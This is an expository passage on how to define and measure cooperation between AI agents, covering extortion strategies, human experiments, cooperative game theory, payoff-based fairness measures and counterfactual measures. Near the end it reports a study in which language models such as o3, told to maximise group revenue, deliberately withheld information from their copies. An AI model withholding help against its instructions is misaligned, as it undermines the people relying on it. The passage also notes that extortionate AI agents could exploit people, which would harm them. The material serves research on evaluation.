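An evaluator who compared the two agents' separate rates would notice the imbalance but might misread it. Against a partner who always cooperates, an agent that cooperated at random in 7 out of 11 rounds would have the same cooperation rate as the factor-3 extortioner, and the scores would also be the same. But the partner could raise its own score from 1.91 to 3.55 by always defecting against the random agent, while always defecting against the extortioner would lower it to 1. The strategy is extortionate because of how it responds to the partner's moves, so an evaluator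 has to break the rate down by what happened in the previous round. Tewolde and colleagues do this in part by reporting how often their models cooperated after each of their co-players' moves.

Extortion also differs from playing a best reply. The best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect every time, which would score 5. The extortioner settles for 3.73, which leaves the partner a reason to keep cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a partner who made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score. With an extortion factor of 5, all ten plotted runs ended at the extortioner's best outcome, where the extortioner scored 3.94 and the partner 1.59.

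A partner who understands that it is being extorted can refuse to go along. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing also lowers the partner's score, so it makes sense only if the extortioner might give way or the partner cares about more than its score. Extortioners also do badly against each other. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012) that if each of two players guarantees itself twice the other's gain, both gain nothing.

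### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that it was a program or how long the game would last. Each point in the game above was worth €0.10, so the payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. Thirty students faced an extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 or 1.5. The other thirty faced a "generous" program, which also rewarded cooperation but never came out ahead of its partner in the long run. In all four versions, a student would have earned most by always cooperating.

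The extortioners beat their partners but earned less than the generous programs. The factor-3 extortioner averaged €0.192 a round, about half of the €0.37 it would have earned from a partner who always cooperated, while its generous counterpart averaged €0.237. Students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against extortioners and in 67.7 percent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. A student who resisted the factor-3 extortioner by cooperating 10 percent less lost €0.011 a round and lowered the program's payoff by €0.029.

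This is a problem for anyone who treats a high cooperation rate as a good score. A student who gave in completely would have scored 100 percent, much higher than one who held out for a fairer division, so an AI agent trained to raise its cooperation rate would learn to give in.

Perhaps the students weren't resisting and simply hadn't worked out that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, and more than half of the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) investigated this in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* with 256 students, using the factor-3 extortioner and its generous counterpart. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they were playing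 a computer.

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when the game was long and the students knew they were playing a program. In those games, it averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program averaged 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. The generous program still earned more in 500-round games where students did not know, so time to learn can't fully explain the result. People seem more willing to accept a bad split from a machine than from what may be another person, which is a reason to worry about AI agents that tell people they are machines when bargaining with them.

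People also extort one another. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports an experiment in which some players had more power than their partners. The powerful players who behaved like extortioners cooperated in 37.1 percent of rounds and their partners in 59.2 percent, an average of 48 percent. In groups without an extortioner, both roles cooperated in 51.9 percent of rounds. Extortion therefore made little difference to the average rate of cooperation, but payoffs differed far more. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, whereas both roles earned 22.1 without extortion.

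Extortion succeeds only in some circumstances. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that participants tried to extort in several games, but succeeded only where extortion strategies were part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts just made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion was profitable only because players could win a €10 bonus for competitiveness. People may also want an extortioner to represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected someone to play for them and favoured candidates who got other groups to contribute while contributing less themselves.

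### Games without a cooperative move

Most activities have no move called "cooperate". *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) gives the example of a hunter, who scouts, tracks, runs and shoots. None of these actions is cooperative or uncooperative in itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to *policies*, meaning an agent's whole way of acting, and treat cooperativeness as a matter of degree.

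In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples that grow back. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a time. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the other agent leaves more apples for the one who fired. Leibo and colleagues used the rate of firing as a measure of aggression. They classed policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above a higher one as defecting, and left those in between unlabelled. They then checked that the two groups of policies produced payoffs that met the conditions for a social dilemma. In their other game, Wolfpack, they measured cooperation by the number of wolves near the prey at each capture, since all of those wolves share in the reward.

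These measures are sensible, but each one captures a single feature of behaviour. An agent in Gathering that never fires, but takes nine apples out of ten because it is quicker than the other agent, would be perfectly cooperative by the firing rate. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, by Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, uses randomly generated games in which the number of options and their payoffs change each time, and labels for the moves aren't available. Strategies like tit-for-tat can't be applied directly in these games, and the paper's "cooperation rate" is a measure of total payoff.

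Asymmetric games raise a different difficulty, because more than one move could reasonably be called cooperative. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) changes the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky so that the friends get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they split up. Both choosing Bach gives the highest total, 5, while both choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off friend the most. Tossing a coin to decide between the two gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs. If one developer trains an agent to maximise the total and another trains an agent to help the worse-off party, each agent makes the move its developer considers cooperative, but the moves don't match and both get nothing.

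Stastny and colleagues would call it uncooperative to insist on payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, since the total is lower, the inequality is greater and the worse-off agent gets less. But many cases are less clear. In a game they built, two agents collect coins, including "Cooperation coins" that they can only pick up together. These coins give the highest total but favour one agent. An agent that cares about equality would sometimes let the other take a "Disagreement coin" for itself without retaliating. An evaluator who counted Cooperation coins would give this fairer arrangement a lower score.

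### Cooperative game theory

The word "cooperative" also has an older technical use. *Cooperative game theory* studies what groups can achieve when their members can make binding agreements. It leaves out the moves and starts from a value for each possible group, or *coalition*. In the joint job, the value is 10 for A alone, 10 for B alone and 60 for both together. The agents cooperate if they form the coalition, however they divide the 60. EVEN and LOPSIDED are two divisions of the same 60, so both count as cooperation, and this notion of cooperation is non-evaluative.

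There are several ways to decide how a coalition should divide its total. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. For A and B, the core contains every division of the 60 that gives each at least 10. EVEN and LOPSIDED are in the core, but LOSS is not. The *Shapley value* gives each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the coalition could form. Whoever joins first adds 10 and whoever joins second adds 50, so each gets the average, 30, as in EVEN.

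The core and the Shapley value can conflict when there is a third agent. Suppose another worker, C, could do the job in B's place, but there is still only one job. A with either worker is worth 60, and all three together are worth 70, since the spare worker earns 10 alone. The core then contains a single division, 50 for A and 10 for each worker. If B got any more, A and C would have less than the 60 they could earn without B. The Shapley value is about 36.7 for A and 16.7 for each worker. So the stable division gives A the whole joint surplus, while the Shapley value gives part of it even to the worker who doesn't do the job.

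Theorists who want fair divisions have to add fairness as a further requirement. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, do this for groups that pool data to train a shared model. One set of their axioms gives members a reason to take part, for instance by requiring that nobody gets less than they would alone. A separate set covers fairness, including equal rewards for equal contributions. They also add an axiom of balanced reciprocity, which requires any two members to gain equally from each other's participation. In the joint job, EVEN satisfies this axiom because A and B each gain 20 from the other's participation. LOPSIDED violates it because A gains 38 and B gains only 2.

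Filter and colleagues argue that such an imbalance gives power to the member who gains less, because that member can threaten to leave. By that reasoning, B should be able to bargain its way out of LOPSIDED. Whether it can depends on facts not included in the coalition values, such as whether B knows what A gains and whether A would believe the threat.

Bargaining theory offers more rules. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both lead to EVEN in the joint job, where A and B have the same outside option and can divide the money as they like. The two solutions can give different divisions when one party can gain more than the other, and the agreement to cooperate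 provides no grounds for choosing between them.

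## Cooperation as a good joint outcome

An evaluator can also judge cooperation by the parties' payoffs instead of their moves. This works in games that have no move called "cooperate", and it can account for how the parties divide the gain. But there are several ways to decide from payoffs whether the parties cooperated. The table applies five of them to the joint job, where u is an agent's net payoff and d is the value of its outside option, which is 10 for both agents.

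| Measure | Formula for two agents | EVEN | LOPSIDED | LOSS | NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | uA + uB | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Do both gain? | uA > dA and uB > dB | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Product of gains | (uA − dA) × (uB − dB) | 400 | 76 | Undefined | 0 |
| Smallest gain | the lower of uA − dA and uB − dB | 20 | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| Equality index | 1 − (gap between uA and uB) / (2 × total) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1 |

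The product is undefined for LOSS because the measure applies only when no agent falls below its outside option. Multiplying A's gain of 45 by B's loss of 5 gives −225, but if both agents lost 5, the product would be 25, the same as if both gained 5. The product is therefore not a meaningful measure when an agent loses.

EVEN gets the best score on every measure. Scores vary most across measures for LOPSIDED, which matches EVEN on the first two but gets only 19 percent of EVEN's score on the product of gains and 10 percent on the smallest gain.

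### The total

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) measure cooperation by the *collective return*, which is the sum of all agents' payoffs in an episode (one run of a game from start to finish).

The total is an obvious choice when all agents receive the same payoff, because whatever maximises the shared payoff also maximises the total and is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). In mixed-motive games, a high total may come with a very unequal division. In one of the simulated games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the most productive group left its poorest agent with nothing. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) calls total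 resources a naive metric because it doesn't penalise groups in which one agent does all the work while the others free-ride, and doesn't distinguish cooperation from coercion. In the joint job, the total doesn't reveal either kind of exploitation.

Total welfare can be high without the parties doing anything together. Two agents who never meet may reach the highest total available by each doing as well as possible alone. Forcing a rich person to give money to the poor may also raise total welfare, but few people would call that cooperation.

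Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. If each unit is worth twice as much to A as to B, we should double A's payoffs before adding. EVEN then totals 90, LOPSIDED 108 and LOSS 115, so the deal in which A misleads B has the highest total. If each unit is worth twice as much to B instead, EVEN still totals 90, but LOPSIDED totals 72 and LOSS 65. The three cases tie in the original table only because we assumed that a unit is worth the same to A and B.

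### Pareto improvements

Asking whether everyone gains avoids this problem, because it compares each party only with itself. This standard excludes harmful exploitation, as in LOSS, but allows mutually beneficial exploitation, however small the exploited party's gain.

A Pareto-optimal outcome is easy to confuse with a Pareto improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three outcomes are Pareto-optimal: mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player defects on the other. One-sided defection is Pareto-optimal because moving to mutual cooperation would reduce the defector's payoff from 5 to 3. A researcher who counted every Pareto-optimal outcome as cooperation would therefore have to count one-sided defection. But one-sided defection is not a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, because the exploited player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Similarly, LOSS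 is Pareto-optimal among the four cases of the joint job but is not a Pareto improvement on NONE.

An evaluator also has to choose a baseline for measuring improvement, such as the agents' outside options or their payoffs in a Nash equilibrium. These two baselines are the same in the joint job if the agents would otherwise work alone, but they can differ a lot. If two agents are stuck in a bad equilibrium that neither can leave by acting alone, any deal that makes both slightly better off is a Pareto improvement on that equilibrium, even if it leaves both worse off than if they had never dealt with each other.

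### The product of gains and the smallest gain

The product of gains comes from the Nash bargaining solution. With a fixed joint surplus, the product is highest when the parties gain equally, and it falls to zero when one of them gains nothing. Changing the units of one party's payoffs can change how outcomes compare by total gain, but not how they compare by product. Doubling A's payoffs doubles the product for every outcome, so LOPSIDED's product is still 19 percent of EVEN's.

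An egalitarian standard ranks outcomes by the smallest gain any party gets. It is stricter about LOPSIDED than the product is, because A's gain of 38 can't make up for B's gain of 2. But unlike the product, it depends on the units. If each unit were worth 20 times as much to B, B's gain in LOPSIDED would count as 40, and the smallest gain would be A's 38. The smallest gain in EVEN would still be 20, so LOPSIDED would rank higher.

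Both measures also depend on what counts as zero gain, which isn't always the outside option. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each player's lowest payoff anywhere in the game. In the joint job, this is 10 for A but 5 for B, because B gets only 5 in LOSS. EVEN then scores 20 × 25 = 500 and LOPSIDED scores 38 × 7 = 266. LOPSIDED's score rises from 19 to 53 percent of EVEN's only because LOSS would leave B worse off than the outside option.

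In most of their games, Mohamed and colleagues use a version that doesn't subtract a baseline payoff. They add 1 to each agent's average payoff, take the geometric mean and then subtract 1. This gives 30 for EVEN, 24.2 for LOPSIDED, 17.3 for LOSS and 10 for NONE. This version makes sense where an agent that does nothing earns nothing, but in the joint job it ranks LOSS above NONE, even though LOSS leaves B worse off than working alone. A score named after Nash therefore does not necessarily penalise harmful exploitation.

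Different measures of a good joint outcome can agree in tests, so researchers may think the choice between them hardly matters. Cobben and colleagues wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as negotiations over autonomous weapons, each based on a game with two players and two options. They compared the total payoff, the lower of the two payoffs and the product of the players' gains, and found that all three measures gave the same best outcomes in 90 percent of scenarios. They therefore report only the total in their main results, where the 15 models they tested reached the best outcome 61 percent of the time.

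But this agreement depends on the games. Cobben and colleagues used symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs, to study strategic problems separately from differences in power or information. Exploitation often depends on those differences. All the disagreement came from Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve, both get 0 if they crash, and otherwise the driver who goes straight gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. The total is 6 whether one or both swerve, but when only one does, the lower payoff drops from 3 to 1 and the product from 9 to 5. A pair in which one side always gives way therefore gets the maximum score under the total. The two outcomes have equal totals in about 150 of the study's 379 Chicken scenarios.

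### The equality index

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, often report equality separately. The usual index comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's game, agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and can hit each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps. The paper argued that no single number can describe how such a group is doing, and proposed four: efficiency (the total reward per time step), equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect rewards, on average) and peace (how rarely agents are out of the game after a hit).

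For *n* agents, the equality index is

E = 1 − (the sum of |ui − uj| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2*n* × the total payoff)

The fraction is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. In LOPSIDED, A and B are 36 apart. The numerator counts the pair in both orders, which gives 72, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 60 = 240, so E = 1 − 72/240 = 0.70.

An equality index (E) of 0.70 is less good than it looks, because E can't fall to zero if no payoff is negative. When one agent gets everything, E is 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. So for two agents, 0.70 is only 40 percent of the way from the worst possible score to the best, and scores for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The index also doesn't work when payoffs can be negative. For example, two agents with payoffs of 5 and −4 have a total of 1 and an equality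 index of −3.5.

The result also depends on which quantities go into the formula. If we use gains over the outside option instead of payoffs, LOPSIDED scores 0.55, close to the minimum. If we use only the payments and leave out the labour, it scores a near-perfect 0.92.

NONE scores 1, the same as EVEN, so agents that never work together can get a perfect equality score. So can a group that has destroyed its shared resource and left everyone with the same tiny amount. Researchers therefore usually report equality alongside other measures. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it, follows Perolat and colleagues in using several measures, including the Gini coefficient. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports the share of agents that cooperate,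 the average resources per agent and the Gini coefficient.

The total and the equality index together distinguish all four cases of the joint job. But neither includes the outside options, so they can't show that B lost by taking part in LOSS. If B could have earned only 2 alone, the same payoffs of 55 and 5 would have left B better off, and both scores would be unchanged.

### Pareto-better equilibria

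In an online discussion of whether cooperation can be defined precisely, one participant proposed that it means "playing Pareto-better equilibria", so agents cooperate when they settle on a Nash equilibrium that is a Pareto improvement on another. The participant offered this as a useful approximation and acknowledged that it conflicts with other sensible definitions, for example on whether agents with identical interests are cooperating when they merely coordinate.

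To apply it to the joint job, suppose each agent proposes EVEN, proposes LOPSIDED or stays out, and the job goes ahead only if both propose the same terms. There are three equilibria in which the agents don't randomise. If both propose EVEN or both propose LOPSIDED, neither gains by changing its choice, since that would leave it with 10. If both stay out, neither can start the job alone. EVEN and LOPSIDED are both Pareto improvements on staying out, so both count as cooperation. LOSS is not an equilibrium of this game, because B would never knowingly propose terms that leave it with 5.

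*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) turns a similar idea into a score, which measures how far an AI agent's partner falls short of what it would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In the game above, B's worst such equilibrium is LOPSIDED, so the benchmark is 12. Staying out leaves B 2 short, while LOPSIDED leaves no shortfall. An agent in A's position could therefore reduce the shortfall to zero without ever offering B a better deal than LOPSIDED.

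If a definition requires cooperation to be an equilibrium, players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't cooperate even if both choose "cooperate", because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of that game. The game would have to change before cooperation was possible.

### Making good outcomes stable

Tewolde and colleagues proved a theorem about four ways of changing a game. Players can play repeatedly with the same partner, meet new partners who see their past behaviour, let a mediator choose their moves under a plan everyone knows in advance, or sign contracts that make payments depend on what each player does.

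The theorem applies when every player strictly prefers some combination of moves to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Each of the four mechanisms can then sustain the preferred payoffs in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game onwards, so it doesn't rely on threats a player would have no reason to carry out. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough, and partners need to see a detailed history.

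In the proof, the players make the preferred moves as long as everyone else does, and if anyone deviates, they all go back to the original equilibrium. This threat is credible because nobody gains by departing alone from an equilibrium.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 a round, while one who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. If δ is the probability of another round, cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

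Mutual cooperation gives both players equal payoffs in this game and in all four social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues tested. But the theorem covers any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to some equilibrium, even if the payoffs are unequal. In the joint job, that includes EVEN and LOPSIDED, and it would include a deal that left B with 10.01. It doesn't include LOSS, because B prefers to work alone.

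The condition on δ makes very unequal deals harder to sustain. Suppose A and B repeat the joint job, and either can cheat once to get an extra *t* before both go back to working alone. An agent that usually gains *g* a round over its outside option will keep to the deal if δ ≥ *t*/(*t* + *g*). If *t* is 10, EVEN is stable when δ is at least 0.33. In LOPSIDED, B gains only 2 a round, so δ must be at least 0.83. At δ = 0.8, the probability Tewolde and colleagues used in their main experiments, the agents could sustain EVEN but not LOPSIDED. At 0.9 they could sustain either. Making agents more patient, or their relationships longer, can therefore stabilise exploitative deals as well as fair ones.

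The theorem also doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. Tewolde and colleagues note that everyone defecting throughout is still an equilibrium in their modified dilemmas. Contracts add even more possibilities. In one of their examples, a player chooses between an action that gives the players 0 and 10 and an action that gives them 1 and 0. Without a contract, the player chooses the second. If the other player promises to pay 5 for the first action, both end up with 5. A payment of 2 would also work, leaving them with 2 and 8, as would a payment of 9, leaving them with 9 and 1. Being able to make a binding contract therefore doesn't determine the size of the payment. Some kinds of contract do rule out outcomes with a lower total than the players could achieve, but Tewolde and colleagues warn that these contracts can divide the total unequally.

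This openness is partly deliberate, because the mechanisms are meant to work for agents that care only about their own payoffs. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls the mechanisms morality-agnostic and argues that evaluations also need to ask who benefits and who bears the burdens.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Building agents that want a fair outcome, and not just any outcome that everyone prefers, may not solve the problem, because the agents may have different standards of fairness. In the joint job, the product of gains, the smallest gain and the equality index all favour EVEN because the agents have the same outside option. If A could earn 20 alone instead of 10, the joint surplus would be 30. Equal gains would then give A 35 and B 25, but equal payoffs would still give each agent 30.

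| Division of the 60 | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains | Smallest gain | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 35, B 25 | 15 | 15 | 225 | 15 | 0.92 |
| A 30, B 30 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 1 |

If A's agent accepts only equal gains and B's agent accepts only equal payoffs, the joint job won't happen. A will have 20 and B 10, although either division would have made both better off. An evaluator who saw only the payoffs couldn't distinguish this failure from one between two selfish agents who each demanded nearly everything.

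Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It arises in bargaining problems, which are games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Agents can reasonably disagree because no standard has every attractive property. Ranking outcomes by the product of the parties' gains gives the same order whatever units we use, but it can leave a party worse off after an available outcome becomes more valuable. Ranking them by the smallest gain avoids that problem, but the order depends on the units.

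Stastny and colleagues tested how much this disagreement matters in their game with Cooperation and Disagreement coins. They trained some agents to maximise total reward and others to maximise total reward minus a penalty for inequality. All the agents punished partners that seemed to defect. Pairs that both maximised total reward scored 0.82, where 1 is the best possible, and pairs that both had the inequality penalty scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 or 0.12, depending on which agent had which role. Agents sometimes misclassified a partner's attempt at a fair outcome as defection and punished it.

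To avoid favouring one standard, Stastny and colleagues scored each outcome under every standard they used in that game and kept the highest score. Each score is the improvement over a complete failure to cooperate, divided by the largest possible improvement under that standard. Taking the highest score is reasonable for testing whether agents reached an outcome that some standard supports, but it is very lenient towards exploitation. If the total is one of the standards, LOPSIDED and LOSS both score (60 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 1.

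One solution is for the people who deploy the agents to agree on a measure of welfare in advance. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, design learning agents that maximise the agreed measure and temporarily punish partners that depart from it. They use total welfare in their experiments for simplicity, but leave the choice of measure to the people who deploy the agents because they regard it as an ethical judgement.

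When there is no prior agreement, Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept more than one standard. If such an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it chooses again from those it accepts, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

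But a flexible agent is easier to exploit, in the technical sense. In the version of Bach or Stravinsky where both choosing Bach gives the players 4 and 1 and both choosing Stravinsky gives them 2 each, the friend who prefers Bach could deploy an agent that accepts only the highest total. A partner willing to accept either the highest total or equal payoffs would then go along with Bach and get 1. If it had insisted just as firmly on equal payoffs, it might have got 2 or nothing.

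## Cooperation as what an agent does for others beyond self-interest

Payoffs measure how well two agents did, but not what either did for the other. Suppose A offers EVEN in the joint job, so both agents net 30. If B would have refused anything less, A was only looking after itself. If B would have accepted LOPSIDED, A gave up 18 for B's benefit. Some definitions capture this difference by comparing what an agent did with what a self-interested agent would have done in its place.

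In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) propose measuring cooperation by contrast with the outcome that a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. They argue that evaluators often rely on intuition to identify cooperation, and that existing formal definitions lead to confusion and wrong conclusions. Their measure accounts for the other agents' behaviour and lets the evaluator choose how far in time and space to follow the effects. They applied it to several mixed-motive social dilemmas and to predator-prey games with many steps.

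The measure is for *stochastic games*, which move from state to state depending on chance and on what all the agents do. To find out what a self-interested actor would have done, Barnett and colleagues reduce the game to a *Markov decision process*, a planning problem with a single decision-maker. The usual way to do this is to hold the other agents' behaviour fixed and treat them as part of the environment. If a partner takes action *b* in state *s* with probability π(*b* | *s*), the probability that the agent's action *a* leads to state *s′* is

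the sum over all *b* of π(*b* | *s*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

We average the agent's rewards over the partner's actions in the same way, then use standard planning methods to find the best policy for the agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a different reduction, which treats all the agents as one planner and works only when they have the same payoff. That reduction finds the best joint plan but doesn't show whether agents acting independently would carry it out.

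### Scoring the joint job

A simple score of this kind is B's payoff from A's actual choice minus the payoff B would have got if A were self-interested. Suppose A proposes the terms and B accepts any that leave B with more than 10. If A's only options are EVEN, LOPSIDED and NONE, a self-interested A picks LOPSIDED. The table also gives the scores if we compare total payoffs instead of B's, and if A could have misled B.

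| A's choice | Score by B's payoff | Score by the total | Score by B's payoff if A could mislead B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 30 − 12 = 18 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| LOPSIDED | 12 − 12 = 0 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| LOSS | Not an option | Not an option | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| NONE | 10 − 12 = −2 | 20 − 60 = −40 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

EVEN scores 18 when measured by B's payoff and 0 when measured by the total payoff, because the 18 units A gave up all went to B and no new units were created.

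The last column, where A can mislead B, is less reassuring. A self-interested A now chooses LOSS, because it gets 55 instead of 48. LOPSIDED then scores 7, and A scores 5 just for leaving B alone. A looks more cooperative than before on the same terms, only because it passed up a chance to do something worse.

Once A has offered LOPSIDED, B can accept and net 12 or refuse and net 10, so a self-interested B accepts and scores 0. Neither agent has acted beyond self-interest, so on this measure the deal involved no cooperation, even though it created a surplus of 40. The same is true of any trade in which each side takes the best terms it can get. If B instead refuses LOPSIDED because the terms are unfair, A nets 10 instead of 48, so B scores −38, while A scores 0 for proposing those terms.

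The measure still makes sense for an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave when its incentives change. If A accepts a deal that benefits A, that is no evidence that A would treat B well when treating B badly would benefit A more. But it is strange to describe two agents as not cooperating at all when they complete a job that neither could do alone.

### How far ahead to look

The choice of horizon can change a score a lot. Suppose A and B can do the joint job ten times, but after one LOPSIDED deal B will work alone for good. We can find A's self-interested plan by working backwards. In the last round, LOPSIDED is best for A because it brings A 48. In the round before, LOPSIDED brings 48 now and 10 later, for a total of 58, while EVEN brings 30 now and 48 later, for 78. EVEN is better in every earlier round too. So a self-interested A offers EVEN nine times and then LOPSIDED,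 which gives B 282 over the ten rounds.

If A actually offers EVEN all ten times, B gets 300 and A scores 18. If the evaluator instead scores each round separately, a self-interested A would have picked LOPSIDED every time, so A scores 18 a round, or 180 in all.

The longer horizon seems more accurate, since A had a selfish reason to offer EVEN in nine of the ten rounds. But it also means that reciprocity mostly stops counting as cooperation. Against a tit-for-tat partner in a long prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player cooperates in every round but the last. So two players who keep cooperating because each would retaliate against defection would score close to zero on this measure, even though they are the textbook case of cooperation.

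### Partners who would have put up with worse

Holding the partner's behaviour fixed also produces odd rankings. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a self-interested player defects whatever its partner does. Cooperating instead raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 3 if the partner cooperates, for a score of 3, and from 1 to 5 if the partner defects, for a score of 4. So a player scores more for cooperating with a partner who takes advantage of it than with one who cooperates in return.

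Extortion strategies score surprisingly high under this definition. A self-interested player would always defect against a partner who always cooperates, leaving the partner with 0. Press and Dyson's extortioner with a factor of 3 leaves that partner with 1.91 a round, so it scores 1.91. But if the partner would have learned to defect in response to constant defection, extortion might itself be the self-interested plan, and the score could fall to 0. An evaluator therefore needs a model of how the partner would have reacted to behaviour that never happened, which is difficult to build when the partner is a human or a language model.

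Another problem is that a mistake that benefits the partner looks like generosity, because the comparison is with a competent self-interested planner. If A means to offer LOPSIDED but mistypes the terms and offers EVEN, it scores 18.

### When helping costs nothing

Comparing an agent with a self-interested one gives no clear answer when helpers lose nothing by helping, because a self-interested agent then has no reason either to help or to refuse. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested language models in this situation. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces from the others. Senders kept a copy of whatever they sent and lost nothing by sending it. The models were instructed to cooperate to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking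 for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished tasks immediately.

The eight models, all from 2025, did worse than this program, and more capable models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as the program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent as many. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system makes all the requests, a shortfall suggests that agents are not sharing. When the system answers all the requests, a shortfall suggests that agents are bad at asking for information or submitting tasks.

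| Model | Normal runs | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Yadav and colleagues also make a counterfactual comparison, but they ran the alternative instead of imagining it. Their comparison separates unwillingness from incompetence better than a total would. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in normal runs, but Flash shared readily and did the rest of the task poorly, while o3 did everything well except sharing.

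The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 percent of requests in normal runs but did much worse when the system made the requests automatically. A model that was simply unwilling to share shouldn't do worse when its copies ask for more, so the number of automatic requests may itself have hurt performance. However, Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 of the models' private thoughts and found explicit decisions to withhold information. They acknowledge that such thoughts may rationalise a choice rather than produce it.

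A small bonus for each truthful answer got the models that had withheld information to share more. With the bonus, a self-interested agent would share, so sharing would no longer count as cooperation under a measure based on going beyond self-interest, even though the group completes more tasks.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies a related idea to games instead of agents. It estimates the smallest exchange of rewards that would align each agent's interests with the group's, using three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if each player passes a share *e* of its payoff to the other, cooperating with a cooperator still brings 3, but defecting against one brings 5 − 5*e*. An exchange of 40 percent therefore removes the temptation to defect. In the joint job, A and B would have to exchange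 half of what they net before EVEN was as good for A as LOPSIDED. But if the group's interest is just the total, they need no exchange, because LOPSIDED already maximises the total.

### Other points of comparison

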